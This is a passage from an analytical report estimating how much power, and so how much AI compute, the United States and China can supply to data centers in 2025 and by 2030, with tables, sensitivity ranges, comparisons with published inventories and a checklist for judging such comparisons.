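| New firm capacity | 6.6 / 12.4 / 16.9 | 94 / 111 / 177 | Capacity measured, credits judged |
| Growth in other peak load | 6.8 / 6.8 / 5.5 | 86 / 46 / 46 | US forecast; China measured except low case |
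| Firm capacity lost to closures | 7.3 / 3.4 / 1.7 | 0 | Judgment |
| Spare firm capacity | 0 / 2.2 / 9.7 | 8 / 65 / 131 | Calculated |
| Deliverable power | 5 / 10 / 14 | 10 / 20 / 40 | Judgment |
| Usable grid power | 0 / 2.2 / 8.0 | 8 / 20 / 40 | Smallest of the three |
| Usable on-site power | 0.6 / 0.9 / 1.2 | 0 | Judgment |
| Total | 0.6 / 3.1 / 9.2 | 8 / 20 / 40 | Calculated |

The low case for energy assumes that new Chinese wind and solar farms have the 7% yield of early 2026, and the high case assumes that new thermal plants in both countries run 90% of the time. Other demand is the growth in demand in 2025 minus data centers' share of it. That share comes from BloombergNEF, except in the American high case, which uses the IEA's figure of one half. American closures, all treated as coal, are 8.7 GW in the low case (everything owners had planned), 4 GW in the central case (twice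 the first-half figure) and 2 GW in the high case.

The low and central cases count wind and solar as zero firm capacity and rate batteries at 19% and 57%, respectively. The high case uses PJM's 2029/30 ratings for everything. US peak growth is NERC's 11 GW minus the data center share. Chinese peak growth is the 49 GW rise of summer 2026 in the central and high cases. The low case uses 92 GW, the rise if the heat had pushed the peak to 1,600 GW. Capacity credits already allow for breakdowns, so the table subtracts no further reserve.

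The American delivery figures start from Morgan Stanley's August estimate of 15 GW of grid capacity and 15 GW of projects under construction over three years. That is 10 GW a year, or 5 GW counting only the grid capacity. The high figure is the roughly 14 GW that Goldman Sachs expected to open in 2026. For on-site power, we assume that between half and all of the 1.6 GW operating at the end of 2025 was new that year and missing from the EIA's count, and that 77% of it is usable.

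China's delivery figures are the least well supported in the table, because no source gives a limit on how much data center load the Chinese grid could connect in a year. The grid absorbed 56 average gigawatts of new demand in 2025, and the central case assumes it could have taken another 20 GW for data centers. China's on-site row includes nothing for green direct connection, because campuses that use it still need the grid on windless evenings.

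In the central cases, China leads by between six and seven to one. The American total is smaller than the growth in US data center demand in 2025, which was 4.0 to 5.2 average gigawatts based on the BloombergNEF and IEA shares, so older plants must have supplied some of that growth. Chinese data centers took only about 3.4 average gigawatts of the 20 GW that the central case allows.

### What could be available by 2030

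The second estimate covers the four years from mid-2026 to mid-2030 and includes idle plants. It counts only power beyond what data centers were already using.

| | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output from idle plants | 62 / 125 / 250 | 75 / 150 / 300 | Gap measured, usable share judged |
| Output of new plants beyond other demand | 8 / 17 / 32 | 5 / 71 / 71 | Forecast |
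| Spare energy | 70 / 142 / 282 | 80 / 221 / 371 | Calculated |
| Spare firm capacity today | 0 / 15 / 30 | 37 / 100 / 163 | Capacity and peak measured, credits and reserve judged |
| New firm capacity, after closures | 28 / 42 / 56 | 336 / 400 / 444 | Forecast |
| Growth in other peak load | 27 / 27 / 22 | 329 / 329 / 329 | Forecast |
| Spare firm capacity | 1 / 30 / 64 | 44 / 171 / 278 | Calculated |
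| Deliverable power | 20 / 40 / 56 | 40 / 80 / 160 | Judgment |
| Usable grid power | 1 / 30 / 56 | 40 / 80 / 160 | Smallest of the three |
| Usable on-site power | 6 / 20 / 27 | 0 | Forecast |
| Total | 7 / 50 / 83 | 40 / 80 / 160 | Calculated |

The idle-plant row is a quarter, half or all of the gap between each country's peak load and its average output. The American surplus from new plants is four times the yearly figure in the first table. China's is based on its plan to add 300 GW a year. Yew and Wen report that two-thirds of this should be renewable. At 2025 capacity factors, the plants added in one year would produce 78 GW on average, while other demand would grow by about 60 GW. The low case again uses the 7% yield for wind and solar.

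China's spare firm capacity today is what its plants can supply at peak, minus the record peak load of August 2026 and a 5% reserve for extreme weather. China adds 84 GW of firm capacity a year in the low case, 100 GW (the CEC's "effective" figure for 2026) in the central case, and 111 GW in the high case. Peak load grows by 4.9% a year, plus the same 5% reserve.

Goldman Sachs's estimates imply that the United States has about 30 GW of capacity above a 15% reserve. The central case includes half of that, because regions can't always share spare capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates 15 GW of new firm capacity a year, while developers' 2026 plans imply 22 GW. Subtracting 8 GW a year for closures leaves 7 to 14 GW, and the central case uses the midpoint, 10.5 GW a year.

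The estimate assumes that delivery continues at the yearly rates in the first table. The low figure for on-site power assumes that capacity doesn't reach Cleanview's upper projection for 2027 until 2030. The central figure is Enverus's forecast, excluding plants that had opened by November 2026. The high figure assumes the 40 GW in SemiAnalysis's title.

In the central case, China could supply 80 GW and the United States 50 GW, a ratio of 1.6 to one. China's lead is much smaller than in the first estimate because the United States has almost as much idle energy and a large pipeline of on-site plants, while connections limit how much of its surplus China can use. Energy isn't the limit for either country in any of these cases, so terawatt-hours are the wrong basis for forecasting American shortages.

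### Which assumptions matter most

The ranges below come from changing one assumption between its low and high values and leaving the rest at the central case.

| Estimate | Central (GW) | Assumption with the largest effect | Range (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 additions | 3.1 | Capacity credits for batteries, wind and solar | 0.9–5.2 |
| China, 2025 additions | 20 | Deliverable power | 10–40 |
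| US, by 2030 | 50 | Spare firm capacity today | 35–60 |
| China, by 2030 | 80 | Deliverable power | 40–160 |

The American result for 2030 depends almost as much on new firm capacity as on today's reserve. Varying new firm capacity moves the result between 36 and 60 GW, and varying on-site plants alone moves it between 36 and 57 GW. If campuses halved their draw in the tightest hours, firm capacity would no longer be the limit, and the total would rise to 60 GW. More flexibility than that wouldn't help without faster connections.

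Delivery limits China's estimate to 80 GW. Firm capacity would become the tighter limit only if peak load grew by more than 6% a year, instead of 4.9%. If Chinese utilities can connect any campus that a company wants to build, the estimate rises to the firm capacity figure of 171 GW.

### From power to compute

For the 2025 additions, the conversion uses the chips companies were installing at about that time. Assuming a PUE of 1.2, an American site with GB200 racks runs about 1.03 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of site power, and a Chinese site as efficient as Horinger runs about 0.4 million. For 2030, the American figure rises to 2 million, which matches Nvidia's Rubin racks. The Chinese figure stays at 0.4 million, because Huawei's 950 is less efficient than the chips at Horinger and the 960 should roughly make up the loss.

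The estimate of chip supply starts from 2026 production, which is 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The United States gets 16.6 million of Nvidia's if it receives the same 72% share that Epoch AI found for AI compute installed since 2022. From 2027 to 2030, yearly output stays flat in the low case, grows by 50% a year in the central case and doubles every year in the high case. Doubling would bring Huawei's output to 14 million in 2030, which is within Somala's optimistic range.

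| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 additions: what the power could run | 0.6 / 3.2 / 9.5 | 3.2 / 8 / 16 |
| 2025 additions: one year of chips | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| 2025 additions: result | 0.6 / 3.2 / 9.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 |
| By 2030: what the power could run | 14 / 100 / 166 | 16 / 32 / 64 |
| By 2030: four years of chips | 66 / 202 / 498 | 3.5 / 11 / 26 |
| By 2030: result | 14 / 100 / 166 | 3.5 / 11 / 26 |

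Power limits how much compute the United States can add in every case, while China is always limited by chips. In the central case, the United States adds about nine times as much compute as China by 2030, with less than two-thirds as much power. China adds more compute only in the American low case. All three Chinese cases exceed that case for the 2025 additions, with 0.9 million compared with 0.6 million, but only the Chinese high case exceeds it by 2030, with 26 million compared with 14 million.

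The American total depends heavily on the choice of chip. With GB200 racks, 50 GW would run 52 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. The total could also be too low, because the table assumes nothing better than Rubin through 2030, while Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. For China, the largest uncertainty is whether companies can import chips. Even in the low case, China has the 5 GW needed to run the three million H200s discussed earlier.

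### Counts of what exists and what companies plan

One way to test these figures is to compare them with an inventory of existing data centers. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled one of 9,946 sites from public records for *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They classed a site as AI-oriented if they found direct evidence of AI hardware, or if its power density, cooling and size resembled those of known AI sites. For 2030, they added companies' disclosed expansion plans.

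Epoch AI started from chips instead. It added up the rated power of the AI chips sold since 2022 and multiplied the total by 2.5, its usual factor, to cover the rest of the site. This gave about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming all those chips ran at full power at once. Epoch AI also tracks individual sites, 99 at its latest count. Everlyn and colleagues count data centers of every kind. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces* (2026) gives a forecast for American data centers in 2030.

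| Count | What it covers | US (GW) | China (GW) | World (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | AI-oriented sites | 9.2 | not given | 13.8 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips sold | not given | not given | 30 |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | 99 AI sites | most of the total | few sites | 20.4 |
| Everlyn and colleagues, end of 2026 | All data centers | 56 | over 24 | about 111 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2030 | AI-oriented sites, disclosed plans | 35.3 | 2.5 | 48.5 |
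| DIGITIMES, 2030 | Data centers | 118 | not given | not given |

The fourteen-to-one American lead in disclosed plans for 2030 probably greatly overstates the real lead. Five Chinese projects described earlier total more than 2.5 GW. VNET's site, Alibaba's Zhangbei and Huawei's Horinger should together have about 0.74 GW of IT power by early 2028, or 0.9 GW with overheads, and Z.ai and DeepSeek each plan a site of around 1 GW. Huawei's chips from 2026 alone need about 3 GW.

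When Xie and colleagues find no public evidence about a data center, they treat it as unknown rather than as having no AI chips, and they don't claim that the missing sites don't exist. Their 2030 figure can include only published plans. These limits leave out a lot in China, where, according to Everlyn and colleagues, the biggest tenant doesn't file the annual reports that American listed companies do, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

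Other researchers also have incomplete data on China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts sites tracked by Epoch AI, includes only three Chinese sites among its 86 and attributes this to what open sources can verify. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its Chinese data as a lower bound and left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters.

Electricity use supports the same conclusion. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) puts consumption by Chinese computing centers at about 170 TWh, or 19 average gigawatts. Xie and colleagues expect Chinese AI sites to use 15.2 TWh in 2030, only 9% of that. Much of the 170 TWh goes to ordinary cloud and storage work, but it is hard to believe that AI sites will use so little four years from now.

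Disclosures can be misleading about the United States too. The largest campus in the 2030 count is Fermi America's stalled Matador project. Even so, the American total of 35.3 GW looks low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its tracked sites cover 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. If they have a similar share of the power, the world had about 44 GW of AI data centers in early December 2026. A 72% American share would be 32 GW, close to what Xie and colleagues expected for 2030. The range for coverage puts the American figure between 19 and 49 GW, and even the low end is twice their count for 2024.

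Any such count goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power in early November. A month later it listed 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Horinger's compute therefore went from 7% to 5.5% of Colossus 2's, although nothing had changed at Horinger.

### Do the estimates fit?

Adding the central estimate of 50 GW to the 56 GW that Everlyn and colleagues count gives 106 GW of American data centers in 2030, a little below DIGITIMES's 118 GW. The research firm 451 Research, cited by Live in the Future, expects American data center demand to grow from 61.8 GW in 2025 to 134.4 GW in 2030. That is 14.5 GW a year, or 58 GW over four years, also above the central estimate but well below the high one.

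Data centers' share of national electricity gives a rougher check. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) quotes EPRI's projection that data centers will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030. If total consumption grows at the IEA's rate, that is an average of 50 to 95 GW, or 19 to 64 GW more than Goldman Sachs's figure for 2025. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that in the IEA's base case, American data centers use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. That is an average of 27 GW, near the bottom of the range of increases.

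Average demand is lower than capacity, so these forecasts are closer than they look. Epoch AI finds that sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity. The 62 GW of capacity that DIGITIMES's forecast implies would then draw 37 to 50 GW on average, but it would still need nearly 62 GW at the busiest hour unless operators agreed to cut their use.

Some forecasts exceed even the high case, which allows for about 21 GW a year, a third of it from on-site plants. CFi.CN's *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who expect 92 GW of American data centers by the end of 2027 and another 52 GW in 2028. Starting from 56 GW, that would require adding 36 GW in 2027 alone.

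Selvaraju and colleagues forecast that China will have just over 60 GW of data centers by 2030, about 36 GW more than the present 24 GW. This increase is less than the low estimate of 40 GW, so Chinese companies could carry out those plans even if connections were slow and firm capacity were tight. Caixin Global (2025) gives a much higher figure, with data centers using 6% of China's electricity in 2030, or about 790 TWh. That doesn't match the 17% annual growth it also reports, which would raise Chinese data centers' use from about a quarter of the world's 415 TWh in 2024 to about 270 TWh in 2030, or 2% of the national total. The 6% may be data centers' share of the growth in demand, which is what BloombergNEF estimated.

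### A checklist for published comparisons

Mistakes in these comparisons can make either country look stronger. CFi.CN includes 12 GW of new data center capacity in the 53 GW of power the United States added in 2025, although data centers use power rather than supply it. Live in the Future finds only 6.6 GW of dispatchable plants in the American plans for 2026 because it excludes 24 GW of batteries. At PJM's ratings, the same plans provide 26 GW of firm capacity. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes Morgan Stanley's 47 GW shortfall as the gap left after adding on-site gas turbines, but the bank didn't count those turbines in its figure.

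A reader can catch most of these errors by asking seven questions. The answers below apply to Lehane's claim that China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW.

1. Do both totals count the same things? Probably not. The American figure appears to include batteries and leave out rooftop solar, while the Chinese one does the reverse. Matching the definitions would widen China's lead.
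2. Are the plants finished? Yes, both totals are for completed plants, so neither depends on developers' schedules.
3. Does the figure measure capacity or energy, and for one year or the whole fleet? It is one year's capacity. China's lead in electricity generated by all plants is about 2.4 to one.
4. How much of the capacity is firm? Wind and solar made up about 356 GW of the 429 GW, and planners can count on little of that after dark.
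5. What did other customers take? The claim doesn't subtract anything. In 2025, growth in other demand used nearly half of what China's new plants could produce and about half of what the American ones could.
6. Can the power reach a data center in time? The totals contain no information about power lines or connection times, and they miss on-site plants that don't report to the EIA.
7. Which chips would it run? The ratio of 8.4 to one leaves chips out, although they limit China's computing in every case estimated above.
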